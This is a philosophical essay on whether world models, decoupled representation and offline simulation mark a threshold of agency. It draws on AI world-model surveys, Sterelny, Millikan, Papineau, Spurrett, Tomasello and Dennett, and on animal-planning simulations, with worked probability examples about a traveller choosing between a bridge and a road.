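# Whether World Models and Offline Simulation Mark a Threshold of Agency

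## What the question asks: models, simulations, goals and agents

A world model is an internal structure from which a system can derive how the world is and how it would change, including under different actions. An agent, roughly, is something that acts for the sake of an outcome. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how closely world models and agency are connected. On one view, the decisive step toward agency came when creatures could represent the world without being set to act on that representation, and could try out actions in their heads before taking them. On the other, a system could model the world very well and run simulations constantly without wanting anything.

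The idea that minds carry models goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company, traces the term "world model" to Craik and fairly calls it one of the most overloaded in AI. A video generator that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames is called a world model, and so is a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly. The definitions need some care because several of the arguments depend on them.

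### World models and simulation

The usual notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. The world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$. A transition model, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation to the true transition probabilities whose error stays within a fixed bound. This definition does not involve preferences, and the paper defines even the environment without a reward function.

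A system with such a model can feed the model's output back in as input to produce a whole imagined course of events. This is hard because small errors compound. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, therefore separates one-step predictors from simulators. A simulator has to stay usable over many steps, and its imagined futures have to change sensibly when the actions change and obey the laws of the domain, such as that cups don't fall through tables.

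Offline simulation means running a world model to work out what would happen, without acting and without current input driving the process. The word "offline" has a history in psychology. Slides from the University of Edinburgh quote Wilson's 2002 description of mental structures that evolved for perception or action but came to run "decoupled from the physical inputs and outputs" they originally served. (Machine-learning researchers also use "offline" in a different sense, for training on a fixed batch of data.) A related idea is decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks some feature of the world without committing its owner to any one response. It comes from work by Kim Sterelny and Peter Godfrey-Smith on the evolution of cognition, and Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's account.

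Recent surveys disagree about how much more the definition should require. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term for models that capture how a robot and its surroundings change under the robot's actions, which excludes models that only generate plausible video. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, distinguish a world model from a generic predictor by three features: it conditions on actions, it can run for many steps, and its predictions serve a further purpose such as planning or safety checks. The third feature makes a link to decision-making part of the definition. Chu and colleagues leave it out, and count a weather emulator as a world model although no planner is attached to it. Their definition is better for asking whether modelling leads to agency, because the other settles part of that question by stipulation. Even under the stricter definition,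 though, a model may serve decisions that someone else makes.

### The bridge and the road

Suppose a traveller has to get to market and can go by the bridge or by the road. A world model gives a flood tonight a probability of 0.25. If the ground stays dry, the bridge gets the traveller there on time with probability 0.9; if the river floods, with probability 0.3. The road does so with probability 0.6 whatever the river does. Over both kinds of weather, then, the bridge succeeds with probability

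$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75.$$

Someone can do this sum the evening before, indoors, with no view of the river, and it is a small offline simulation.

Three systems can use this same model. The first is a forecaster, which only reports 0.75 for the bridge and 0.6 for the road. It is a predictor, because its outputs are estimates of what is or will be the case. The other two are planners. A planner also needs an objective, here a utility function $U$ that assigns a number to each outcome. It uses the world model to pick the action with the highest expected utility, $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,U(s')$. One planner assigns a utility of 1 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late, and the other assigns the reverse.

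| System | Bridge | Road | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster (chance of arriving on time) | 0.75 | 0.60 | Reports both numbers |
| Planner that wants to be on time (expected utility) | 0.75 | 0.60 | Takes the bridge |
| Planner that wants to be late (expected utility) | 0.25 | 0.40 | Takes the road |

The two planners agree about every fact concerning the river, the bridge and the road, and they go opposite ways.

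A policy is a rule that maps a system's situation to its action, such as "take the bridge". A system can follow this rule without modelling anything. A model-free learner, which stores how well its past actions turned out but does not explicitly learn how the world responds to them, would arrive at the same rule after enough trips by both routes. On an ordinary day, an observer could not tell it from the first planner. If heavy rain upstream raises the chance of a flood to 0.6, however, the planner recalculates, gets 0.54 for the bridge, and switches to the road before setting out. The model-free learner keeps taking the bridge until it has been late often enough to change its stored values.

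Suppose that past travellers in this example used the bridge only on dry days. A predictor trained on their records would learn, correctly, that people who took the bridge arrived on time nine times in ten. But a traveller who crosses regardless of the weather has only a 0.75 chance of arriving on time. In the notation of causal inference, the first number is $P(\text{on time} \mid \text{bridge})$ and the second is $P(\text{on time} \mid \operatorname{do}(\text{bridge}))$, where "do" marks an action imposed from outside. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns that an observational predictor is not automatically a model of interventions. A system can therefore be very good at forecasting the kind of behaviour it has observed but still predict poorly what would happen if someone acted differently.

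### Describing and choosing

Chu and colleagues call a world model "descriptive", because it approximates how states evolve under actions, and a planner "normative", because it chooses actions to optimise an objective given those predictions. They argue that keeping the two separate lets engineers tell whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or a wrong objective, and lets them use one model with many planners. A traveller may arrive late because the forecaster's flood estimate was off or because the planner's objective was to arrive late, and each fault needs a different repair. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, while a pizza drone with a mistaken map may set its delivery down in traffic.

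Li's essay similarly sorts world models into renderers, which output images, simulators, which output states of the world, and planners, which output actions. A planner must receive a goal along with its observations. GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather by advancing hundreds of atmospheric variables one time step at a time, is a simulator with no planner. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, classes it as a scientific simulator rather than an agentic world model because it selects no interventions.

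A world model that predicts reward is still only making predictions, although including reward can make the distinction between predicting and choosing look less clear. Many world models in reinforcement learning predict the reward along with the next state, and Zidan and colleagues include it in their basic formula. The forecaster could likewise predict that this traveller will be pleased with probability 0.75 if sent by the bridge, without choosing a route. Choosing happens when some procedure uses the predicted rewards to pick the action with the largest one.

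Describing the world and choosing actions may still not be separate inside a real machine. World Labs argues that rendering, simulating and planning all draw on the same knowledge of geometry and physics, and expects the categories to merge. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a model can feed a planner, train a policy or answer queries as a simulator, and these are different uses rather than different classes of model. It also describes some recent robotic systems that generate the predicted future and the action together. Chu and colleagues grant that model-based reinforcement learning usually trains the model and the policy side by side, and claim only that their roles remain distinct. That seems right. It is enough to show that describing differs from choosing, but not how often training produces a system that does one without the other.

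### What counts as an agent

"Agent" is the hardest of these terms to define. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to start from human intentional action and then struggled to say anything positive about simpler forms. AI researchers often start with simpler systems. Richens and colleagues use "agent" for a policy that maps a history and a goal to an action, and some writers in the field count even thermostats as agents. Others make a world model part of the concept. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) is concerned with the capacity to model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the option that best advances one's goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists an "outcome model", a representation of how actions relate to outcomes, as one of three conditions for functional agency, and finds that a thermostat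 has no such model.

This second definition of agency already requires agents to have world models. A more neutral measure is goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's outputs come about because of the outcomes they would bring about. The forecaster has none. It reports 0.75 because the sum comes to 0.75, and it would report the same number even if the report sent the traveller into the river. A planner's output, by contrast, changes when its utility function changes, even if the facts stay the same. Turning this contrast into a formal test for systems whose internals nobody can read is a separate problem. Goal-directedness also comes in degrees, as Levine says of agency in general. A thermostat maintains a set temperature, a chess engine plans many moves toward checkmate, and a human being chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades.

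### The threshold claim

The threshold claim is that decoupled representation with offline simulation is the key step to agency. "Key step" can mean at least three things.

Calling world models and offline simulation a threshold of agency can mean that they are necessary for it, so that nothing without them is an agent. A single clear case of a goal-directed system with no world model would refute this, so the argument depends on whether thermostats, model-free learners or simple animals are clear cases.

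Or it can mean that the step is sufficient, so that anything with these capacities is an agent. The forecaster seems to be a clear counterexample, since it has the model and runs the simulation but pursues no goals. A defender could call the forecaster an agent in some thin sense, but that would make the claim trivial. Or the defender could reply that the forecaster exists only as a thought experiment, and that any real system able to simulate the world well will have acquired goals along the way. This second reply deserves an answer, but it is an empirical claim about how animals evolve and how networks learn, so calculations about bridges can't settle it.

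The most modest reading is that agency has many grades and that simulation raised it more than any other change did. In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello sorts the ancestors of modern humans into four types of agent: early vertebrates were goal-directed, the first mammals intentional and the first apes rational, while early humans could also act as agents together. On his account, mammals were the first to simulate possible actions before acting, so agency existed before simulation. Tomasello (2024), in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, finds a similar order in children, who are goal-directed from birth but at first represent only what is actual and come to imagine possibilities later. This counts against the claim that simulation is necessary for agency. It leaves open whether the mammalian step was the largest, because the order of the stages does not show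 how far apart they are. The Edinburgh slides describe the offline use of motor machinery as "no great evolutionary leap", since the machinery itself is old, but credit it with opening the way to model-based deliberation. The size of the step therefore depends on whether one measures the change in the machinery or the abilities that followed from it.

By contrast, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a system can model the world without having goals. They distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. They worry about implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that arises in training without any designer having specified it, but they attribute it to imitating people and to rewarding outputs for their effects, not to modelling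 itself. Their view contradicts the sufficiency reading but is compatible with the necessity reading, since every agent could have a world model even if many world models belong to no agent.

For AI, the dispute bears most directly on oracles, predictors that can act only by answering people's questions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind, Bengio's Scientist AI, in which a powerful predictor without goals supervises other systems by forecasting the likely consequences of their proposed actions. If modelling the world well enough makes a system an agent, the supervisor will itself need supervision as it improves. If world models and goals are separable, it can improve without acquiring goals, and the risk lies in how people train it and what they connect it to.

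## Decoupled representation: tracking the world without a fixed response

The fullest account of decoupled representation is in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny's book on how something like belief could have evolved from simple reactions. Sterelny starts with a very crude control system, adds complications, and asks what an animal would gain from each one.

### From one cue to many

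The simplest starting point is a detection system, which ties one response to one cue. A cockroach runs when its hair cells register a gust of air, because a gust often means that a toad is striking. In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) sets out Sterelny's account and then criticises part of it. Spurrett also doubts that any real animal is quite this simple, but keeps the detection system as a useful idealisation.

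Ants have a nearly fixed response to their dead. A decaying corpse gives off oleic acid, and ants carry anything that smells of it out of the nest. If an experimenter puts some of the acid on a live ant, its nestmates carry that ant out too, however much it struggles. *Flexible Content* (2005), a blog post that discusses the case alongside Sterelny's earlier work, grants that the nestmates could logically have a false belief that the ant is dead, but argues that this belief adds nothing to the explanation. The post borrows a test from Allen and Hauser's work on animal concepts: an animal with a concept of death should be able to change what it takes as evidence of death. An ant with that concept would start looking for other signs after meeting a few live nestmates that smelled of the acid, but ants have no other way of recognising a corpse.

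An animal can improve on a detection system by using several cues together, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. Reed warblers tell their own eggs from cuckoo eggs by size, colour, shape, when the egg appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest lately. *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (Gärdenfors, 1995) compares a snake with a cat to show how much difference combining cues makes. A snake strikes a mouse by sight or heat, trails it by smell and finds its head by touch, and if the mouse dies in full view, the snake still follows the scent trail to it. A cat combines sight, hearing and smell, and will wait outside a hole for a mouse it can't currently perceive.

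An animal with only robust tracking still has just one response to what it tracks. The warbler either throws the egg out or doesn't. Sterelny's other improvement is response breadth, the ability to respond to the same thing in more than one way. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just stay alert, depending on what else is going on. When an animal has both robust tracking and response breadth, Sterelny credits it with decoupled representations, which track the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". He calls them belief-like because a belief that an eagle is overhead isn't tied to a single behaviour either.

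### Why a hostile world is supposed to favour decoupling

Decoupling takes substantial resources, so Sterelny needs to explain when the benefits would outweigh them. In a transparent environment, simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal, and a detection system works well. In a translucent one (Spurrett also speaks of opacity), the things that matter map onto the available cues in complicated ways. A hostile environment is one that other organisms make translucent. Some predators copy the flash patterns that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. Some beetles mimic the chemical signals that ants use to recognise their own, and the ants feed the beetles. An animal that relies on one cue is easier to fool in this way than one that checks several.

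This idea draws on the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with environmental complexity. On his account, flexible behaviour is worth having where surroundings vary in ways that matter, because an animal with cognition can respond better to the variation.

Sterelny predicts that hostility favours decoupling only where better control is worth the resources it takes and the lineage can evolve it. Many ants have done well with the simple rule.

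Sterelny also conjectures that when a tracking state drives just one behaviour, selection can favour a mechanism that makes more mistakes, as long as they are minor ones such as running from a harmless gust. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (2017) finds a base-rate fallacy in the general form of this claim, which ignores how often predators turn up. In an invented example, a missed predator reduces fitness by ten units and a false alarm reduces it by one. A jumpy detector misses 5% of predators and gives false alarms on 10% of safe occasions, while a calm detector misses 10% and gives false alarms on 5%. If a predator is present half the time, the jumpy detector loses an average of 0.30 units per occasion and the calm one 0.53. If a predator is present one time in a hundred, the jumpy detector loses 0.10 and the calm one 0.06, although each kind of mistake is as harmful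 as before.

Once a state informs many behaviours, a mistake that does little harm in one may do serious harm in another, so Sterelny expects selection to favour general reliability instead. The same paper supports him, given a suitable evolutionary model and measure of reliability. If he is right, decoupling pushes animals toward information that is accurate regardless of how they use it, which is the kind a good world model needs.

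Animals may benefit from decoupling representations from fixed responses even when nothing is trying to mislead them. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, a series of blog posts, argues that using representations to make decisions is sometimes more efficient than relying on reflexes.

### Describing and directing at once

The opposite of a decoupled representation is what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be an inventory, which describes what is in the bag and should match it, or a shopping list, which directs what goes in the bag, so the bag should match the list. A pushmi-pullyu representation describes and directs at once. A hen's food call both signals that there is food here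 and directs the chicks to come and eat it. The chicks come without forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat or working out what to do.

Millikan insists that such a state is more primitive than a belief or a desire, not a combination of the two, because an animal that keeps facts and goals apart needs a way to combine them before it can act, and the chicks don't. She also applies the idea to maps. There is evidence that a honeybee has a map of its surroundings in its head and marks the position of nectar on it in response to another bee's dance. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation. Whether a spatial model in an animal's head is decoupled therefore depends on how many different things the animal can do with it.

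Millikan suspects that people have these states too. Someone who intends to leave at six also expects to leave at six and can plan the evening around it. A single inner state may be both the intention and the expectation. If so, gaining decoupled representations did not mean losing the older kind.

### Decoupled does not mean detached

Gärdenfors makes a different distinction, between cued and detached representations. A cued representation stands for something present or was triggered by something in the recent situation, while a detached one needs no such trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and comes back to fish for termites. He argues that the chimpanzee must have represented a stick and its use before the stick existed. He calls the whole system of an animal's detached representations its inner environment, and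 says the animal can use it to simulate different actions and compare their results before acting. Brinck and Gärdenfors's later *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents* describes a coherent system of this kind as an inner world that models the outer one and supports thinking about what would happen if things were different.

Decoupling and detachment are easily confused, but decoupling concerns what a state leads to, while detachment concerns what triggers it. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, notes that a representation can be decoupled without being detached (though he describes decoupling as independence from a specific stimulus, which is closer to robust tracking). An animal that sees a fruit tree may climb it if hungry or lie under it if hot. Its representation of the tree is decoupled because it can lead to either behaviour, but it isn't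 detached, because the tree is in front of the animal.

Offline simulation requires detachment as well as decoupling, because the animal has to represent situations it is not in. An animal could therefore have many decoupled representations and never simulate anything. The threshold claim combines decoupling and simulation, but evidence that an animal has decoupled representations doesn't show that it simulates.

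### Problems with the definition

Sterelny's claim that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response" looks too simple. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a companion to the blog post on ants, points out that an animal might have response breadth without decoupling if it chose among many behaviours in response to immediate, specialised stimuli. Another might have decoupling without much response breadth if it drew on a large store of memories to make a single yes-or-no decision. The two probably occur together in practice, but that would be a fact about evolution, not a definition.

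In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, a review of Sterelny's book, Papineau (2004) develops a worry that Sterelny mentions in a footnote. A vervet monkey that seems to have one representation of an eagle and several responses to it might instead have separate representations of eagles that are close, at middle distance and far off, each with its own fixed response. Its representations would then count as decoupled only on a coarse description of what it perceives. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau accepts this but prefers a definition that doesn't depend on how finely one describes the animal's perceptions. He proposes to call a representation decoupled when it leads to different behaviour depending on the animal's motivational state, as the representation of a fruit tree does in a hungry animal and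 a hot one.

Whether an animal passes this test depends largely on how it learns. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If it has only linked the bell to pressing, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned that pressing brings food, it will press only when hungry, and it could learn to pull a chain at the same bell when thirsty, using the bell for two different pursuits. Papineau thinks Sterelny's own reading of the rat experiments commits him to this second kind of learning, and so to decoupling in rats. Sterelny, however, conjectures that decoupling may have appeared only when great apes began to track what others know. Decoupling may not be universal, though. Frogs use separate visual information to catch prey and to get around obstacles, and damage to the visual system can destroy one ability while leaving the other intact.

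Papineau's definition is clearer than Sterelny's, but it makes the claim "decoupled representation brings agency" true partly by definition. It counts a state as decoupled only if the state can be used differently depending on a system's motivations, so a system without motivations has no decoupled representations. The forecaster of the previous section, which reports the chance of reaching the market on time but has no motivations, would have no decoupled representations of its own however well it modelled the river. Asking whether modelling leads to wanting therefore requires Sterelny's looser notion, on which a state is decoupled if it isn't tied to any particular response.

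In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen (2010) makes two objections to the looser notion. He argues that decoupled representation as Sterelny defines it does not capture belief, and that, properly understood, it occurs in nearly all multicellular animals. The objections support each other, because if almost every animal has decoupled representations and few have beliefs, the two can hardly be the same thing. Two years earlier, in a research project called *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*, he had looked for the basis of flexible cognition in models.

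Walmsley defends Sterelny's account of control systems against Christensen, who claims that the most complex of these systems evolved as early as the nervous system, and against Akins and Pollon, who object that the simplest cannot explain much of even the most basic behaviour. Walmsley argues that neither criticism calls for a major revision. He concedes that Sterelny gives few details of how the simple systems shade into the complex ones. He also accepts that controlling behaviour often takes continuous coordination, and that the boundary between input and output is sometimes blurrier than the scheme suggests. He builds these points into the account.

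That concession matters because a threshold needs a reasonably sharp change to mark it. If Christensen is right, decoupling is too old and too common to separate agents from most other animals. If Walmsley is right, the grades are still distinct, but much of the variation between them is continuous. On either view, decoupling is weak evidence for a single decisive step.

Papineau suggests that knowledge of causes is a better place to look for decoupled representation. In experiments by the psychologist Tony Dickinson, rats that got food for pressing a lever stopped pressing if food came just as often when they didn't press. They kept pressing if a brief flash came before each free delivery, apparently because the flash could account for the extra food. Sterelny and Papineau agree that this grasp of cause and effect, though impressive, isn't decoupled, since nobody had shown the rats using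 the information for anything except pressing levers. Papineau's explanation is that the knowledge may be only a disposition to press when hungry. Such a disposition can show itself only in lever-pressing, unlike a perception of a tree, which can inform many behaviours.

Papineau thinks most animals store most of their causal knowledge as habit. If so, they can have decoupled perceptions and still lack a world model, because they have nothing to consult about what a different action would bring about. The change that would matter for offline simulation is from habitual to explicit causal knowledge, and Papineau leaves open whether that happened in several lineages or only in our own.

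### Whether beliefs bring desires with them

In the 2003 book, Sterelny denies that the argument for belief also applies to desire, although his earlier *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* had treated response breadth as a precondition for the evolution of preference. The parallel argument would be that an animal with many possible responses needs some way of choosing among them, and that desires provide one.

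Sterelny defines a preference as motivation that rests on a representation of some state of the outside world and goes with reasoning about how to bring that state about. He contrasts preferences with drives such as thirst, which signal that the body has departed from its proper balance. He argues that decoupled representations evolved because the outside world is hard to read and sometimes full of deceivers. The parts of one organism, however, all gain from its success, so they have no reason to deceive each other, and selection should make their signals cleaner over time. An animal with trustworthy signals of thirst, hunger and cold can get by on drives, with a built-in ranking to settle conflicts between them, and doesn't need to represent its goals. Sterelny allows that humans and perhaps a few other species have preferences, which help with new needs and large numbers of options, but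 he thinks the shift from drives to preferences is incomplete even in humans.

Gärdenfors argues for a similar asymmetry on different grounds. A hungry chimpanzee can plan how to get food, but it is hungry now, so it needs only a cued representation of what it wants. Planning for next winter would require a detached representation of a need one doesn't have yet, and on the evidence available in 1995 he credited only humans with that. In his view, squirrels storing food don't count as planning ahead, because they keep gathering even if someone fills their stores.

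Papineau doubts that the line between drives and preferences is as sharp as Sterelny makes it. Many birds and mammals can learn to value new things. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on the way to food, passing the landmark becomes rewarding in itself, and the animal will learn other behaviours to pass it. Papineau argues that humans can want far more things than other animals can simply because they can represent more things to want. On this view, a better model of the world would widen the range of an animal's desires without giving it a new kind of motivation. But the learning has to start from something the animal already finds rewarding.

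Spurrett, who accepts most of Sterelny's account of belief, argues that it does extend to desire. He first questions whether the body's internal signals are so easy to read, since signals can be ambiguous without being deceptive. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The sense of temperature depends on several kinds of receptor spread very unevenly over the skin. The nose has about eight cold receptors for each warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal has to combine such signals to determine its own state, just as the warbler combines cues about an egg.

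Spurrett's other argument is stronger, and it holds even if the body's signals are perfect. A cold animal that knew exactly how cold it was would still have to choose between shivering, huddling with others and moving somewhere warmer. These actions differ in how much energy they use and how dangerous they are. One action can also serve two needs, since most foods supply water as well as nourishment. Spurrett admits that a fixed ranking of drives will often be good enough. But it has the same weakness as a detection system, and where conditions vary a lot, an animal does better if it can learn what different actions are worth and compare them.

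Spurrett defends a more modest kind of desire than the kind Sterelny denies. He says that Sterelny picked the wrong target, and that the core of desire is motivational strength, which requires neither represented goals nor reasoning about means. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) develops this into a positive account, on which preferences represent the expected values of states, actions, or combinations of the two. Both could therefore be right about an animal that has learned values for its actions, as Spurrett expects, but cannot represent a distant goal and plan toward it, as Sterelny expects.

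Sterelny argues that an animal can have a decoupled model of the world without having preferences. It can acquire belief-like states and still be motivated by drives. Such an animal still wants things in the ordinary sense, as a thirsty animal wants water, but its knowledge can improve without changing how it is motivated.

Spurrett argues that preferences come from having many possible actions, each of which can help the animal's survival in some ways and harm it in others, and no simple rule for choosing among them. An accurate model of the world doesn't create that problem, so although he thinks the pressures that produce belief also tend to produce preferences, his view is less favourable to the threshold claim than it looks. The forecaster doesn't face the problem, since its only action is to report its estimate and it has nothing to gain or lose by the traveller's choice of route. Spurrett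 also treats reasoning about means and ends as mainly an achievement of representation, in which the animal simulates what its actions would lead to and then evaluates the results with the same sensitivity to reward that it uses in ordinary experience. On that account, the animal already had wants before it could simulate, and simulation gave it more outcomes to evaluate.

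## Offline simulation in animals: the argument for a threshold and the experiments

The case for treating simulation as a threshold begins with the danger of learning only by acting, since an animal must then make each mistake before it can learn from it, and some mistakes are fatal. With a model of its surroundings, the animal can work out where an action would lead without taking it. In 1943, Craik saw this as the main advantage of his small-scale models. They included the organism's own possible actions as well as the outside world, so the organism could try out alternatives and prepare for situations before they arose. Behaviourists were already discussing internal models in animals in the 1930s, as Johnson (2008) notes in a thesis on how rats represent space.

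*From Focused Thought to Reveries*, a paper on a memory system for a robot, gives a simple example of how an animal could use memory to choose a path. A rat stands at a fork in a maze it knows. When it looks left, it recalls the places A, B and C in order. When it looks right, it recalls X, Y, Z and G, where G is the goal. The rat then goes right without first trying either path.

### From internal testing to agency

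The philosopher Daniel Dennett made internal testing one level of his Tower of Generate and Test. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes its four levels. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures try out actions internally and risk only the better ones in the world. Their name comes from Karl Popper's remark that this ability lets our theories "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have already tried.

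The argument for a threshold starts from the harm involved in trial and error, where an animal suffers every bad result it learns from. An internal model can predict the result of an action the animal has never taken, so where mistakes are harmful enough, natural selection will favour animals that test actions internally. An animal that picks an action because of where it expects the action to lead is acting for the sake of an outcome, which is what agency is. The conclusion is that agency, or most of it, arrived with internal testing.

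Nobody seriously disputes that mistakes can harm an animal or that a model can help it avoid them. Whether selection favours internal testing depends on the environment, and simulations of predators and prey give some idea of how much. The step from internal testing to agency is weaker. A Skinnerian creature also acts because of consequences, although these are the consequences of its past actions rather than the ones it expects. Internal testing also needs a standard for judging outcomes. The rat at the fork prefers the sequence ending in G only because it wants what is at G. Godfrey-Smith insists that a Popperian creature needs an internal "consequence-assessor" as well as a way of generating options, which makes it a planner with a world model and an objective. The argument shows what a model adds to a creature that already has an objective, but not that the model supplies one.

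The behaviourist Edwin Guthrie made a similar complaint in 1935 about Edward Tolman's view that rats learn the layout of their surroundings as well as responses. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Guthrie objected that on this theory "the rat is left buried in thought". Even if we knew everything the rat knows about the maze, we could not predict from that alone that it will walk to the food. According to Johnson, Tolman accepted that learning and cognition could leave an animal lost in thought.

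Tomasello's account of the evolution of agency in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024) avoids the problem by putting goals first. He compares the first vertebrates to simple control systems such as thermostats. In his account, these animals pursued goals but could only decide whether to go ahead with an action. The first mammals could choose between actions because a further level of control let them represent several possibilities, plan, and hold back the options they rejected. The first great apes could also monitor this planning and reconsider a decision when they learned something new. Since these ancestors are extinct, Tomasello relies on experiments with living lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees as stand-ins.

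Tomasello finds the same change in infants. An eight-month-old who sees a toy disappear under a cloth will lift the cloth and take the toy. But an infant this age who has already found the toy under one cloth will often search there again, even after watching it go under a second cloth. Infants reliably choose the correct cloth at around eleven months. Tomasello argues that the younger infants are only deciding whether to reach for something attractive, while the older ones compare two places to search.

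Tomasello also expects each form of agency to have developed gradually from the one before. His work therefore supports at most a change of degree, not the beginning of agency.

Dennett is a gradualist too. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018), he calls his four kinds of creature deliberately oversimplified and suggests what might lie between the Skinnerian and the Popperian kinds. He thinks that simple Popperian creatures may rank their options by immediate feelings, so that a bad option puts them off before they try it. For example, a rat that falls ill once after eating something with a new taste will then avoid that taste. The rat gets some of the benefit of looking ahead, but experimenters can easily fool it because it relies on the association without understanding it. Dennett describes this as a simple substitute for a better model.

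### Whether the stages form one ladder

Godfrey-Smith asks whether animals with the abilities higher up Dennett's tower always have the lower ones too. They seem to near the bottom of the tower. Between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures he adds Humean ones, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. This ability is extremely widespread, and even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has it. Trial-and-error learning, the Skinnerian ability, is patchier. Researchers have found it in bees, crabs and crickets but not, so far, in spiders. Every animal known to have it can also learn in Pavlov's way.

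Godfrey-Smith points out that an animal could in principle be blind to reward and still learn that one event follows another. Evolution would have fixed its response to the second event, and learning would let it respond earlier. He thinks this kind of learning probably evolved first. If so, a simple form of prediction is older than the ability to learn from the results of one's own actions. This gives some support for treating prediction and the pursuit of outcomes as separate abilities, although the animals still had needs and evolved responses that served them.

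Godfrey-Smith argues that above trial-and-error learning, the tower breaks up into several paths that can separate and rejoin. Different paths lead to abstract concepts, causal reasoning, imitation and mental maps. Bees can map their surroundings, learn rules such as "choose the larger one" and copy each other in simple ways, but may have no rich notion of cause. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate.

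An experiment with New Caledonian crows shows that an otherwise clever animal can lack causal reasoning. Someone who sees the wind shake fruit from a branch can work out that shaking the branch by hand would do the same. The psychologist Alex Taylor and his colleagues gave crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box that called for a similar inference. The children discovered the new action, while the crows repeated whatever had brought them food but did not work out how to produce an effect they had seen.

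Godfrey-Smith suspects that the Popperian ability grows out of causal reasoning, perhaps together with some of the other abilities. He considers it demanding and thinks it is unclear whether any animals besides people have it, though some mammals and birds are candidates. He criticises Dennett for sometimes setting a much lower standard, by which any animal that uses information to filter its new behaviours counts as Popperian. Fish meet that standard, and so would an animal capable only of Pavlovian learning.

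If Godfrey-Smith is right, the parts of the supposed threshold can occur separately, so an animal might have a map and pursue goals without ever simulating a route. Living reptiles may be an example. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) reports evidence that reptiles have cognitive maps but less evidence that they plan. This difference could reflect which experiments people have done, a problem Godfrey-Smith raises about surveys of animal learning. He also allows that a single innovation may underlie several of his paths, which would restore something closer to a threshold.

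### When planning pays

Mugan and MacIver asked what kind of environment would make planning worthwhile. They simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it, and gave the prey one of two ways to choose its moves.

The planning prey simulated possible moves by itself and the predator, estimated where they would lead, made one move and then planned again. It could consider at most 5,000 future states per decision. This let it look about six moves ahead, because four possible directions at each step give $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences of six moves. The shortest route to safety took fourteen moves, for which there are $4^{14}$, or more than 268 million, possible sequences. The habitual prey chose from routes the planner had previously taken to safety, favouring those that had earned the most reward. It then followed the chosen route to the end whatever the predator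 did.

In open environments, which represented the middle of the sea, both kinds of prey survived about equally often at all five visual ranges. Seeing further helped the planner, but nearly all its successful routes kept to the edges, so prey that copied those routes did equally well. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles to make 200 environments with ten levels of clutter. The planner did significantly better than the other prey only at intermediate levels, where it hid behind obstacles and misled the predator. With few obstacles there was little to hide behind, and with many there were few routes to choose from. Even at intermediate levels, the planner lost its advantage if it could see only a few squares ahead, because it no longer knew where the predator was.

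The environments where planning helped had patches of cover and open ground, like a savanna. Mugan and MacIver connect this to vertebrates' move onto land around 380 million years ago, which let them see about a hundred times farther. They also think planning probably first evolved in calmer circumstances, such as when an early mammal had to learn its way around new territory by smell. Hunting and escaping predators in patchy terrain would then have favoured a more demanding kind of planning.

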